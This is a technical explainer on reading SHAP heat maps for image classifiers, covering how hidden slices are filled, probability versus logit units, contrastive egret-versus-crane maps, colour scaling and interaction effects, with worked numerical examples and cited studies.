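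These tests mostly gave the inpainter the easy task of covering an object using the scenery around it. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and had DeepFill draw the background, it put feathers and beaks there. SHAP regularly requires the harder kind of filling. Each coalition size has the same total weight in the Shapley average, so about half of the weight belongs to pictures with at least half of the slices hidden. Newer generators have trouble with large gaps too. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to change photographs from one class to another. The paper limited the gaps to half of the picture because the model often just added another object when they were larger.

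Picard and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly realistic fill would still mislead. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow around them. If the explainer hides the snow, the generator draws snow again. If it hides the dog, the generator puts snow there too, adding to the evidence for "husky". On a SHAP map, the snow could then look unimportant and the dog could even be blue.

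One study proposes replacing hidden slices with an image optimised so that the network's last layer receives only zeros. It compared this image with 11 simpler replacements, including flat colours, noise and shuffled pixels, by measuring how much each reduced the network's logits and how unusual the resulting pictures were in terms of the network's internal features. The simpler replacements that removed more information also produced more unusual pictures, and the optimised image did better on the two measures combined. It is an appealing definition of "nothing to see" for one network, but it requires access to the network's layers and a new image for every model. The tests concern ways of scoring explanations, so they do not show that the image gives better SHAP maps.

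### Realistic fills or fixed fills

Some researchers want hidden slices to contain whatever would naturally go with the visible ones. Others want a fill that ignores the visible slices. Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP values, an average over inputs that match the original on the visible features, belongs to the first group. For a model f and an input x, it is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

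Because this is hard to calculate, their software replaced the hidden features with values drawn from the data without regard to the visible ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the hidden features. Lundberg and Lee treated this second formula as an approximation that is valid if the features are independent.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right definition all along. Their argument depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who sees a yellow bill in a photograph can expect a white neck nearby. Someone who paints a yellow bill onto a photograph learns nothing about the rest of it. An explainer controls the model's inputs directly, so it is setting them, and the inputs it leaves alone should keep their usual distribution.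 In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone has set, the model's expected output Y is then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

This doesn't require knowing how bills and necks are related in nature, because the only causal link that matters is the one from the model's inputs to its output.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already shown, without the causal argument, that the first formula can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues compare the two formulas on a model that takes two inputs and returns the first. In the data, both inputs are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), the first formula gives each input 1/4, while the second formula gives 1/2 to the input the model returns and zero to the one it ignores. Janzing and colleagues conclude that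 approximating the first formula more closely makes SHAP worse.

The same error can occur with a photograph. Suppose a classifier gives "egret" a score of 1 if it finds a yellow bill and 0 otherwise, and the generator that fills in hidden slices paints a bill onto any visible neck. The score is then 1 if either the bill or the neck is visible, so both get a value of 1/2, although the classifier doesn't use the neck. If flat grey replaces the hidden slices instead, the bill gets 1 and the neck gets 0.

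A blur also passes this test, because the explainer blurs the photograph once and takes every replacement from that copy. Telea and Navier–Stokes inpainting do not always pass, because what they paint in a slice depends on which of its neighbours are visible. They can fail even though their pictures look far less realistic than a generator's.

The main reply is that a model's response to unnatural pictures may be a poor guide to how it treats natural ones. Filling hidden slices from random photographs can put an egret's head on the side of a freight car, and the experiments on missingness bias confirm the concern, at least for flat colours. Agarwal and Nguyen argue for realistic fills for this reason, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) makes the same case for wildlife images. The causal argument does not answer this objection,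 because it establishes only that the fill should not depend on the visible slices. Black, white, noise and blur all meet that condition, but they can give very different maps.

Another possible reply is that the two formulas measure different things. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes a feature's causal influence on an outcome from its statistical association with that outcome and its usefulness for predicting it. A neck is useful for predicting "egret" even if a particular classifier doesn't use it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) combines the two approaches for tabular data by setting some features and observing another.

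People usually use a SHAP map to find out what this classifier used in this photograph, and for that purpose Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. Credit for a slice that the classifier ignores is wrong, and more realistic pictures do not correct it. Missingness bias is also serious, but a user can measure it and reduce it by using a blur, larger slices, or a vision transformer with the hidden patches left out. A generative fill is still useful for removing one whole object and checking how the score changes, provided someone looks at the filled picture.

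### Repeating the map with a second replacement

No replacement is free of these problems, so the practical test is to make the map twice, with a different replacement each time. Everything else should stay the same, including the slices, the class, the type of score, the number of runs and, for Kernel SHAP, the random masks. The bird tutorial's two sets of maps don't meet this condition because they also differ in the number of runs. It is also safer to check the replacement setting in the code than to rely on the comments. In SHAP's ResNet50 example, a comment describes a blurred background, but the code uses Telea inpainting.

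The two replacements should have different weaknesses. A blur leaves in too much evidence and a flat colour adds edges, so they make a good pair if the colour does not occur in the object. Using both black and white would reveal the white egret problem, but both cover the picture with hard-edged patches, so both could give the same result because of the edges.

A reader comparing a blur map with a grey map should start with their base values. If the photograph scores 0.90, a blurred copy 0.32 and a grey rectangle 0.02, the blur map divides up 0.58 among the slices and the grey map 0.88. Most values will then be smaller on the blur map, even if the model treats the slices the same way. The signs, the ranking and each slice's share of the total are more comparable than the raw values. The Partition explainer can also cut the image differently for each map, because its cuts depend on the scores.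 In that case, the reader can outline the head, the body and the water by hand and add up the values inside each outline.

Looking at a few of the masked pictures usually helps to explain why two maps disagree. If the body has no value on one map and 40% of the total on the other, the replacement used for the first map may have matched the body's colour. If the sky is red on the map made with grey but pale on the map made with a blur, the grey patches themselves probably affected the score.

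*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) applies a similar check to a different task. The study removed objects from pictures to compare how people and vision-language models, which can describe images in words, responded to the change. Because the inpainter might have influenced the result, the study repeated the comparison with a second inpainter of a different design, and the gap between people and models remained. The second inpainter left visible flaws in some pictures, but the check only required that it be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first.

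## From top-k class scores to coloured maps

ResNet50 returns 1,000 class scores for each masked photograph. The explainer keeps the scores for a few classes and calculates a set of SHAP values for each of those classes. A plotting function then draws each set in colour over a faded copy of the photograph.

### How the explainer picks the classes

The bird tutorial requests its four maps with the setting `outputs=shap.Explanation.argsort.flip[:4]`, which sorts the classes from highest score to lowest and keeps the first four. SHAP applies this setting to the scores of the intact photograph, before it makes any cuts. This gives four class numbers, and the explainer uses only those classes' scores from every later run.

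The list of classes stays the same even when the model labels a masked copy differently. Suppose the intact photograph scores 0.62 for egret, and a copy without the head scores 0.10 for egret and 0.60 for crane. The head's marginal contribution to the egret score is 0.52. If the explainer instead used the top class's score for each image, it would compare 0.62 with 0.60 and assign the head a contribution of 0.02, although hiding the head changed the label.

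Each photograph gets its own list of top classes. The tutorial's other picture shows a boat, and its four classes are speedboat, fountain, lifeboat and snowplow. The user can enter class numbers instead, to compare the same class across photographs or to explain a correct class that the model ranked twentieth. In SHAP's *Explain PyTorch MobileNetV2 using the Partition explainer*, a tutorial for a smaller network, American egret is number 132 and speedboat is 814. Softmax doesn't change the order of the classes, so the top four are the same whether the model returns logits or probabilities.

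### A separate sum for each class

Each class c has its own value function $v_c$ and therefore its own base value and its own SHAP value $\phi_{i,c}$ for every slice i. The efficiency axiom applies to each class separately:

$$v_c(\varnothing) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_{i,c} = v_c(N)$$

With invented probabilities for the bird photograph, the four sums might look like this:

| Class | Base value | Sum of SHAP values | Score of intact photograph |
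|---|---|---|---|
| American egret | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Crane | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Heron | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Flamingo | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Flamingo is among the top four classes, although the picture as a whole slightly lowered its score. A class can rank high on the intact photograph even if its SHAP values don't add up to a positive number.

Base values can differ greatly between classes. An older edition of the bird tutorial, SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer*, prints all 1,000 of them. Most are below 0.001, but one is 0.20. If they are in the same order as the class names printed in the notebook, the 0.20 is for "nematode", a kind of worm, and the egret's base value is 0.0004. The values in a nematode map of the bird would then sum to about −0.20, because the intact photograph presumably scores almost nothing for that class.

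To check the sum, a user adds all the SHAP values for one class to the base value and compares the result with the model's score for the intact photograph. The MobileNetV2 example stores a value for each of three colour channels at each of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values per class. Kernel SHAP returns one value per slice, so the user adds the slice values rather than the pixel values of the finished map.

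Both explainers ensure that the total is correct, so a failed check usually means someone has combined the wrong numbers, such as one class's values with another's base value, or logit values with a probability. The check can also reveal a wrong title. For example, a leftover cell in the older tutorial repeats the four bird names for the second photograph, which shows a boat.

### Probabilities, logits and log-odds

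The library's ResNet50 and MobileNetV2 examples use different units. The ResNet50 examples load the network from Keras, a Python library for neural networks, and pass its output straight to the explainer. According to Keras' *application_resnet50*, a reference page for the R version, this network applies softmax by default, so the ResNet50 maps divide up probabilities. The base values printed in the older tutorial are consistent with this, since they all lie between 0 and 1. The MobileNetV2 example also passes on the output unchanged, but that network ends without a softmax, so its maps divide up logits. Users can get logits from ResNet50 by setting `classifier_activation=None`, as Keras' *ResNet models* explains.

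On a probability map, a slice with a value of 0.12 raised the class's probability by 12 percentage points on average. On a logit map, the same value means that the slice raised the class's logit by 0.12 on average. If the other logits stay the same, a rise of 0.12 increases the class's odds relative to any other class by about 13%. This raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.53, but a probability of 0.99 only to 0.991.

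A slice can also appear to matter in one unit but not in another. Suppose a model has only two classes, egret and crane, and both have a logit of 2 on the intact photograph. Hiding one slice leaves the egret logit at 2 and lowers the crane logit to 0. The table compares the logits, the probabilities and the egret's log-odds.

| Score | Slice hidden | Slice visible | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
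| Egret logit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Egret probability | 0.88 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
| Egret log-odds | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Crane logit | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crane probability | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The slice contains evidence for a crane and none for or against an egret. In this comparison, it counts against the egret on a probability map and has no effect on the egret's logit map. Both results are correct, because a class loses probability only when another class gains it.

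The sign can even reverse. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, derives the general rule for softmax. For a small change $\Delta z_r$ in each logit, the change in the probability of class c is approximately

$$\Delta p_c \approx p_c\Bigl(\Delta z_c - \sum_r p_r\,\Delta z_r\Bigr)$$

A slice therefore raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's logit by more than the average change over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose egret and crane start with equal logits, and revealing the neck adds 1 to the egret logit and 3 to the crane logit. The egret's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.12, even though its logit has risen.

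*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) illustrates the same point with a photograph explained for the class "passenger car". A raw class score can reflect evidence for several classes at once. In an explanation of the probability, features of a locomotive count against "passenger car" because they support a competing class.

Probabilities also flatten out near 0 and 1. If only the logit of class c changes, the slope of its probability is $p_c(1-p_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.50 and about 0.01 at 0.99. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives an example from emergency triage, in which a patient's notes contain two warning signs that point to the same decision. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. An equal fall in log-odds from 0.85 to −0.85 would lower the probability from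 0.70 to 0.30. The paper therefore applies Kernel SHAP to log-odds.

This flattening affects SHAP less than it affects a test that hides one slice of the intact photograph, because many of SHAP's masks hide enough of the bird to bring the probability down from the flat part of the curve. Log-odds have the opposite weakness of exaggerating changes in very small probabilities. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001 counts about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, so a slice can get a large value from copies in which the model assigns the egret a probability near zero.

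Other studies have found that the choice of output matters for tabular data too. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* reports that a feature's value can be positive for one output and negative for another, and that the most important feature can change. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the ranking of features over many inputs differs between log-odds and probabilities.

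Logits are better for finding evidence of an egret in a photograph, while probabilities are better for explaining the confidence the model outputs. The caption should include the unit, because the colours look the same for both.

### Why the values cancel across classes

A slice's SHAP values for probabilities add up to zero if one includes all the classes. For any coalition S, the probabilities of all C classes sum to one, so the slice's marginal contributions satisfy

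$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl[v_c(S\cup\{i\})-v_c(S)\bigr]=1-1=0$$

The SHAP value averages these differences over coalitions, with the same weights for every class. Averaging zeros gives zero, so

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\phi_{i,c}=0$$

This holds for Shapley and Owen values, and for estimates of them if every class uses the same masks and calculation. It may not hold with Kernel SHAP's L1 option, which can drop different slices for different classes.

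A slice's values on the four displayed panels need not sum to zero, because the panels leave out 996 classes. Suppose a slice containing most of the bird has values of 0.30 for egret, 0.10 for crane, 0.05 for heron and 0.01 for flamingo. It is red on all four maps. Its values for the other classes must sum to −0.46, but they average less than 0.0005 below zero per class, so most of those maps would show almost no colour there.

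With only two classes, the second map is the first with red and blue swapped. This is also roughly true with many classes if two of them receive nearly all the probability in most of the masked copies.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared logit maps with probability maps, using methods based on gradients instead of masks. They trained VGG-16 to tell 200 bird species apart and chose photographs for which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. The logit maps for the two most probable species looked much alike and differed mainly in strength, while the probability maps were almost complementary.

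They then kept only the positive areas of the second species' map and blurred the rest of the photograph. Before blurring, that species had on average 28.8% of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 46.1% with Grad-CAM maps made from logits and to 75.9% with maps made from probabilities. The probability maps were clearly better at locating what separated the two species. The test favours them somewhat, because it measures relative probability, so finding features that support both species doesn't improve a logit map's result.

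SHAP values computed on logits need not sum to zero over the classes, because logits have no fixed total. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If revealing the sky raised all 1,000 logits by 3, the sky would be red on every logit map even though revealing it did not change the probabilities.

### Egret rather than crane

The American egret map alone can't show why the model chose egret over crane, heron or flamingo, because the neck might support "crane" just as strongly. The older bird tutorial nevertheless attributes that choice to the bump over the neck, citing the red neck as evidence. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?" from "Why P, rather than Q?"

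To explain the choice between egret and crane, we can use the difference between their scores as the value function:

$$v_{\text{diff}}(S)=v_{\text{egret}}(S)-v_{\text{crane}}(S)$$

By linearity, each slice's value for this difference is

$$\phi_{i,\text{diff}}=\phi_{i,\text{egret}}-\phi_{i,\text{crane}}$$

So the map for "egret rather than crane" is the egret map minus the crane map, and it needs no further model runs. *Shapley in Context* (2026) describes the same subtraction for a model that classifies financial text. With invented logit values, the result might look like this:

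| Slice | Egret map | Crane map | Egret minus crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Legs | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Water | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The neck is the reddest slice on the egret map, but the legs contribute far more to the choice between the two birds. A pale slice on the difference map may affect neither class or affect both equally, and showing the two original maps beside the difference map helps distinguish these cases.

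Logits are usually the better unit for this purpose because the other classes drop out completely. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$z_{\text{egret}}-z_{\text{crane}}=\log\frac{p_{\text{egret}}}{p_{\text{crane}}}$$

With probabilities, a third class can still affect the difference between two others. Suppose egret has a probability of 0.60, crane 0.20 and heron 0.20. Hiding a slice that supports only the heron lowers heron to 0.04 and raises egret to 0.72 and crane to 0.24. The egret is still three times as probable as the crane, but the difference between them has grown from 0.40 to 0.48. The slice's marginal contribution is therefore −0.08 to the probability difference and zero to the logit difference.

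If one class's map is to be subtracted from another's, both must come from the same slices, replacement and masks. The requested classes influence where the Partition explainer cuts the image, so the simplest way to ensure this is to request both classes in a single run. Subtracting maps from separate runs can produce red and blue blocks that reflect only different cuts. With Kernel SHAP, sharing the masks also cancels sampling errors that affect both classes equally.

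In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) argue against explaining each class separately, because what matters is the relative size of the probabilities. They give each feature a Shapley composition, a list of positive numbers, one per class, that add up to one. To add a feature's effect, they multiply each class's probability by the feature's number for that class, then rescale the results to sum to one. Doing this for every feature turns the base probabilities into the final prediction. They prove that only Shapley compositions satisfy versions of linearity, symmetry and efficiency suited to sets of probabilities.

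In the two-class example, revealing the slice corresponds to the list (0.12, 0.88) for egret and crane. Multiplying the earlier probabilities, 0.88 for egret and 0.12 for crane, by these numbers gives equal products, which rescale to 0.50 each. With a single fixed replacement, a slice's value on the logit difference map for two classes is the logarithm of the ratio between their entries in the slice's list. The lists therefore contain every pairwise comparison, but with ImageNet each slice would have 1,000 numbers, which no single coloured map can show. The difference map is more practical for comparing egrets with cranes.

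### From values to colours

An older copy of shap's plotting function, which Snyk, a software security company, reproduces on a page of code examples, draws the panels as follows:

1. Show the original photograph in the first column.
2. Add up the three colour-channel values at each pixel, which gives one number per pixel for each class.
3. Collect the absolute size of these numbers from every class and every photograph in the figure, and find the 99.9th percentile, the level that only one value in a thousand exceeds.
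4. Use that level as the limit for both the deepest red and the deepest blue, with zero halfway between them.
5. Draw a grey copy of the photograph at 15% opacity, and lay the colours over it. Values near zero are transparent, so the faded photograph shows through.

All the panels in one figure therefore share one scale and colour bar. If the egret map reaches the limit and the strongest value on the flamingo map is a twentieth of that, the flamingo panel will be almost colourless. Plotted alone, the same values would fill the whole range from pale to deep red or blue. This can easily happen, since SHAP's *image plot*, the example page for the plotting function, requests only the top class for each photograph.

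The scale can make weak values look strong because it depends only on the values in the figure. Suppose a patch of 1,568 pixels has a total value of 0.30 in one photograph, and a patch of the same size has a total of 0.003 in another. If nothing else in either photograph has a larger value per pixel, separate figures will show both patches in the deepest red. If both photographs were in one figure, the weaker patch would have 1% of the full colour and be practically invisible.

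The GitHub proposal *introduce max_val parameter in image plot* describes a case of this problem. A user was explaining the same image at different stages of a model's training to show how the model forgot what it had learned earlier. Each plot had its own scale, so the colours could not be compared between stages. The proposed parameter would let users set the limit, but SHAP's reference page for the function does not list it. Users can instead plot all the maps in one call, or draw them with other software and set the same limits for each. Neither approach makes the colours of a logit map comparable with those of a probability map.

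The cut-off at the 99.9th percentile can also hide differences between very strong values. Four panels of 224×224 pixels contain 200,704 values, and about 200 of them can lie beyond the limit. A block of 14×14 pixels has 196 values, so the whole block can lie beyond it. If one such block on the egret map is ten times as strong per pixel as anything else in the figure, the next strongest area will set the limit, and both areas will have the same deepest red.

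With the Partition explainer, colour also depends on area, because it divides the value of an unsplit region evenly among the region's pixels. If half of the photograph has a value of 0.30, each of its pixels gets about 0.000012, while each pixel in a 14×28 block with a value of 0.05 gets about 0.00013. The block appears more than ten times as strong, although its total value is only a sixth as large. Kernel SHAP maps usually give every pixel the whole value of its slice, so large and small slices with equal values have the same colour. To compare regions on a Partition map, a reader should add up the values inside each region instead of judging by the darkest colour.

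## Reading red, blue and pale regions

A SHAP value allows a reader to make one kind of statement:

A slice's value is how much revealing it changes the model's score for a given class, on average. The average is taken over the possible orders of revealing the rest of the photograph, with a chosen replacement covering whatever is still hidden.

Red means this average is positive, blue means it is negative, and pale means it is small relative to the figure's color scale. On a map from the Partition explainer, the average includes only the orders that keep each block together, and each color describes a whole block.

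Slices that behave very differently can have the same average. A value of 0.10 may belong to a slice that adds 0.10 in every order, to one that adds 0.50 in a fifth of the orders and nothing in the rest, or to one that adds 0.40 in half of them and subtracts 0.20 in the other half. All three would have the same shade of red. Each adds 0.10 on average, but any stronger claim needs evidence from outside the map.

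### The bump on the egret's neck

According to SHAP's tutorial, the "bump" over the bird's neck causes the egret label. The red blocks there support only the weaker claim that showing them raised the egret probability on average, across the orders that the blocks allow and with hidden areas filled in by Telea inpainting. The tutorial's reading goes further by naming a cause and a particular part of the neck. It also makes a comparison with other birds, which needs difference maps.

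The word "causes" is partly justified, because the explainer changes pixels and records how the score changes. Each marginal contribution is therefore the effect of an intervention, and the SHAP value is an average of these effects. But the tutorial's claim is about the label of the intact photograph, and that label changes only if another class scores higher than egret.

If the egret scores 0.62, the crane scores 0.15, and the neck has a value of 0.20, hiding the neck might lower the egret to 0.45 and leave the label unchanged. In a photograph where the two birds score 0.40 and 0.38, hiding a slice with a value of only 0.03 might change the label. Hiding the neck in the intact photograph shows which class then comes first. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites a broader warning from Kumar and colleagues that Shapley-based importance has real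 limits for causal interpretation.

The bump may be too small for the map to isolate. The code for the egret map requests 100 evaluations, but the tutorial recommends 300 to 500 for enough detail. (The comment above the code gives the number as 500, as does the comment above the longer run, which requests 5,000.) In a 224×224-pixel photograph, 100 evaluations are enough for the Partition explainer to isolate one block of 28×56 pixels completely, which takes 62, but not one of 28×28, which takes 126.

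A block of 28×56 pixels can easily contain the bump, the feathers below it and a strip of background, and the explainer would colour them all the same red. The longer run could separate them, but the tutorial gives its interpretation before that run and does not revisit the interpretation afterwards.

A user who suspects that the bump in the neck affects the egret score could make the bump its own slice and run Kernel SHAP. However, hiding that slice also hides the colour and texture of its feathers. Retouching the photograph to smooth the neck, then comparing the egret scores of the two versions, would test the bump's effect more directly.

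### The shape of the speedboat

For its second photograph, the tutorial attributes the classification to the boat's shape, again citing the red blocks. This claim goes beyond the map in a different way, since shape is a property and the map shows only places. Hiding a slice of the hull removes its outline, colour, gloss and texture together, and the score cannot show which of them the classifier was using. The red blocks fit "it is white and shiny" as well as "it is shaped like a speedboat". *CRAFT* (2022) describes this as a general weakness of heat maps, which show the regions a model relies on but not what it detects in them.

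A test of one property changes it and leaves the others alone as far as possible. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues did this with 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 broad categories in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They smoothed away fine texture with a filter that keeps edges, removed colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 shuffle breaks up the outline of the whole object, while a 6×6 shuffle also breaks up the outlines of its parts.

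A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was removed, 83% after the coarse shuffle and only 28% after the fine one. People kept 76% after the fine shuffle. A ResNet50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62%, so the weakness comes largely from the training rather than the network's design.

These results make "shape" a plausible guess for the speedboat, but the word is ambiguous. Most readers probably take "the shape of the boat" to mean its overall outline, whereas the network with basic training depended far more on the contours of parts. The figures are averages over many objects, and shuffling adds false edges where the pieces meet, so they don't show what happened with this boat.

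Making the same alterations to the speedboat photograph would be more informative. If its score stayed high after smoothing and removing the colour but fell sharply after shuffling, that would support the tutorial's reading in a way that no SHAP map can.

The outline of a boat also runs through many blocks. If the classifier responds to the whole outline, the effect of each block depends on the others, and a map with one number per block does not show this.

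### Redundancy, joint need and cancellation

Three invented cases, each with two slices, show what can produce the colours. In the first, the photograph contains two egrets, and either is enough for a score of 0.9. In the second, the classifier responds to a bill and a neck only when both are visible. In the third, a patch of reeds (the first slice) raises the egret score by 0.2 when the bird is hidden but lowers it by 0.2 when the bird is visible.

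| Case | Neither visible | First only | Second only | Both visible | Value of first | Value of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Effect reverses | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the first case, whichever egret appears first adds 0.9 and the other adds nothing. In the second, the slice that appears first adds nothing and the other adds 0.9. Each slice comes first in one of the two orders, so each slice averages 0.45 in both cases and the maps are identical.

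Covering one of the two egrets leaves the score at 0.9, but covering either the bill or the neck lowers it to 0. Someone who wants to crop the photograph, or who worries that a branch might hide part of the bird, needs to know which case applies. They can find out by running the model once more with one of the two red slices hidden.

The reeds in the third case get a value of zero because their two effects cancel out. The null player axiom guarantees that a slice with no effect gets zero, but a slice with a value of zero may still have an effect. A pale region is therefore poor evidence that the classifier does not use it. The slice may also resemble its replacement, contain two parts with opposite effects, or look pale only because another value in the figure is much larger. Before reporting that a model "does not use the background", one should at least check its output with only the background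 hidden and with only the background shown.

A blue slice lowered the score on average but may have raised it in some arrangements. Hiding that slice in the intact photograph won't necessarily make the classifier more confident.

### Slices that matter together

Game theory has a second quantity, the interaction, for what two players add as a pair beyond what they add separately. When there are only two slices, it is

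$$I_{12}=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

This gives −0.9 for the two egrets, +0.9 for the bill and neck, and −0.4 for the reeds and the bird. The sign separates the first two cases, which the SHAP values could not do.

With more than two slices, the interaction between two of them is averaged over which of the others are visible. In *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024) express it in terms of ordinary Shapley values. They merge the two slices, calculate the pair's value, and subtract the value each slice would have if the other stayed hidden throughout. In the earlier egret example, the merged head and body have a value of 0.81. The head would get 0.52 without the body, and the body would get 0.41 without the head. The interaction is 0.81 − 0.52 − 0.41 = −0.12, so the head and body partly replace each other. For the head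 and the water, the interaction is 0.55 − 0.44 − 0.07 = +0.04.

Features can interact negatively without being redundant, as the reeds and the bird do. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter test for redundancy: either feature alone should nearly suffice, and the two together should neither greatly exceed nor contradict the stronger one. The two egrets pass because the score is 0.9 with either one alone and with both. The reeds fail because they score only 0.3 alone and lower the bird's score from 0.7 to 0.5.

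*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes that individual Shapley values cannot reveal such combinations and points to an extension that adds interactions for pairs, triples and larger groups. Including groups of every size, up to the full set of slices, loses no information about the score, but the result is no longer a map, since 50 slices have 1,225 pairs even before larger groups are counted.

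Sumiyasu and colleagues avoid the long list by looking for a small group of patches that together give a high score. Their method, MoXI, starts with an empty picture and reveals the patch that gives the highest score on its own. It then repeatedly adds the patch that raises the score most, given those already visible. With 196 patches, this takes at most about 19,000 runs of the classifier.

MoXI can choose different slices than the reddest ones. Suppose a picture contains the digits 8, 8, 5 and 1, and the score is the sum of the distinct visible digits, so a second 8 adds nothing. The Shapley values are 4 for each 8, 5 for the 5 and 1 for the 1. Revealing the digits from highest value to lowest shows the 5, then one 8, then the other 8, and the 1 last. MoXI would reveal 8, 5 and 1, reaching the full score of 14 with three digits. When Sumiyasu and colleagues trained a network on pictures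 of this kind, MoXI's choices gave higher accuracy than the Shapley ranking with two or three of the four digits visible.

They also tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a small vision transformer that classified all of them correctly when intact. With only 4% of each picture visible, or about eight patches, accuracy was 90% for MoXI's patches and 25% for the patches with the highest Shapley values. In a photograph of a duck on the sea, the patches with the highest Shapley values were all on the duck, while MoXI's also included some of the sea.

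MoXI has an advantage in this test because it chooses each patch for its effect on the score as patches are added, which is close to what the test measures. The Shapley values were also estimates from 200 samples. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and it shows that the reddest slices in a map, taken together, are not necessarily the best evidence in the picture.

Several red slices can be parts of the same reason. In *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026) cut a photograph of a brown bear into 247 SLIC regions and estimated their values. Seven of the ten regions with the highest values were on the bear's shoulders. A reader who counted red regions would count the shoulders as seven pieces of evidence instead of one.

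The paper's method reduces the remaining value of regions that share joint credit with those it has already chosen. Its ten regions had a total Shapley value 27% lower than the original ten, but they shared 67% less credit with one another. That is a reasonable trade for someone who wants a varied list of cues, although the list isn't necessarily more accurate.

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) extended the approach to networks that locate objects as well as name them. The researchers trained a detector on pictures, 70% of which had a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box. For an aeroplane, their method highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker, while two older methods highlighted only the marker. Neither older method was SHAP, so the example supports looking at groups but does not show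 that a SHAP map would have missed the aeroplane.

They describe their method as the best case and Shapley values as the average case. Their method searches for the order that keeps the score as high as possible along the way and credits each patch with what it adds in that order. For the two egrets, this would give 0.9 to one bird and nothing to the other, although the birds are interchangeable. Such a map is useful for finding a sufficient group of patches, but a patch outside the group may have been just as good.

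### Red regions that lower the score

Like the reeds, the contextual distractors that Nagarajan and colleagues studied in October 2026 reverse their effect, but they can appear red. In the red-marker experiment, they analyzed 100 cat pictures on which the marker's effect changed sign. For ResNet-50, the marker raised the cat logit by an average of 0.35 in the fifth of masked copies with the weakest evidence for a cat, and lowered it by 0.37 in the fifth with the strongest. The patches covering the marker still had an average Shapley value of +0.22.

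The natural examples come from Salient ImageNet, a collection in which people judged whether the features a network responds to belong to the main object. One is the burning stove, whose fire received 3.60 logits even though it lowered an already high stove score. Another is a photograph labelled "flagpole" that contains an American flag. Adding the flag to a copy with a clearly visible pole lowered the flagpole logit from 9.87 to 7.05, yet the flag's patches received SHAP values totalling 3.76.

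The alternative they propose, the least core, divides up the same total by a different rule. With the scores shifted so that the empty picture has zero, it looks for values $x_i$ that solve

$$\min_{x,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i\ \ge\ v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } S$$

Here ε is the largest amount by which any coalition's share falls short of its own score. A small ε limits the credit a distractor can receive. If the slices other than the fire already get a high stove score together, they must receive nearly all of that score, which leaves little for the fire. The fire can receive at most ε more than the amount it adds to the score when all the other slices are present.

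That last term explains why the least core often changes the shade of a region without changing its colour. The flag still received +1.77, and the fire's value also stayed positive, so the fire would still be red on a least-core map of the stove. The 354 distractor regions that Nagarajan and colleagues analysed for ResNet-50 averaged 2.34 with Shapley values and 1.26 with the least core. In the marker experiment, the ResNet-50 average was only 0.04, and only the vision transformer's was negative, at −0.22.

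Regions were selected only if they raised the score on average when the visible evidence was weak and lowered it when the evidence was strong, with the expected sign in at least 60% of the sampled copies in each group. In a comparison group that excluded such reversals, Shapley values were lower on average than least-core values, 0.61 against 0.84. So Shapley values do not give more credit than least-core values to every region that affects the score. Nagarajan and colleagues limit their conclusions to the selected regions.

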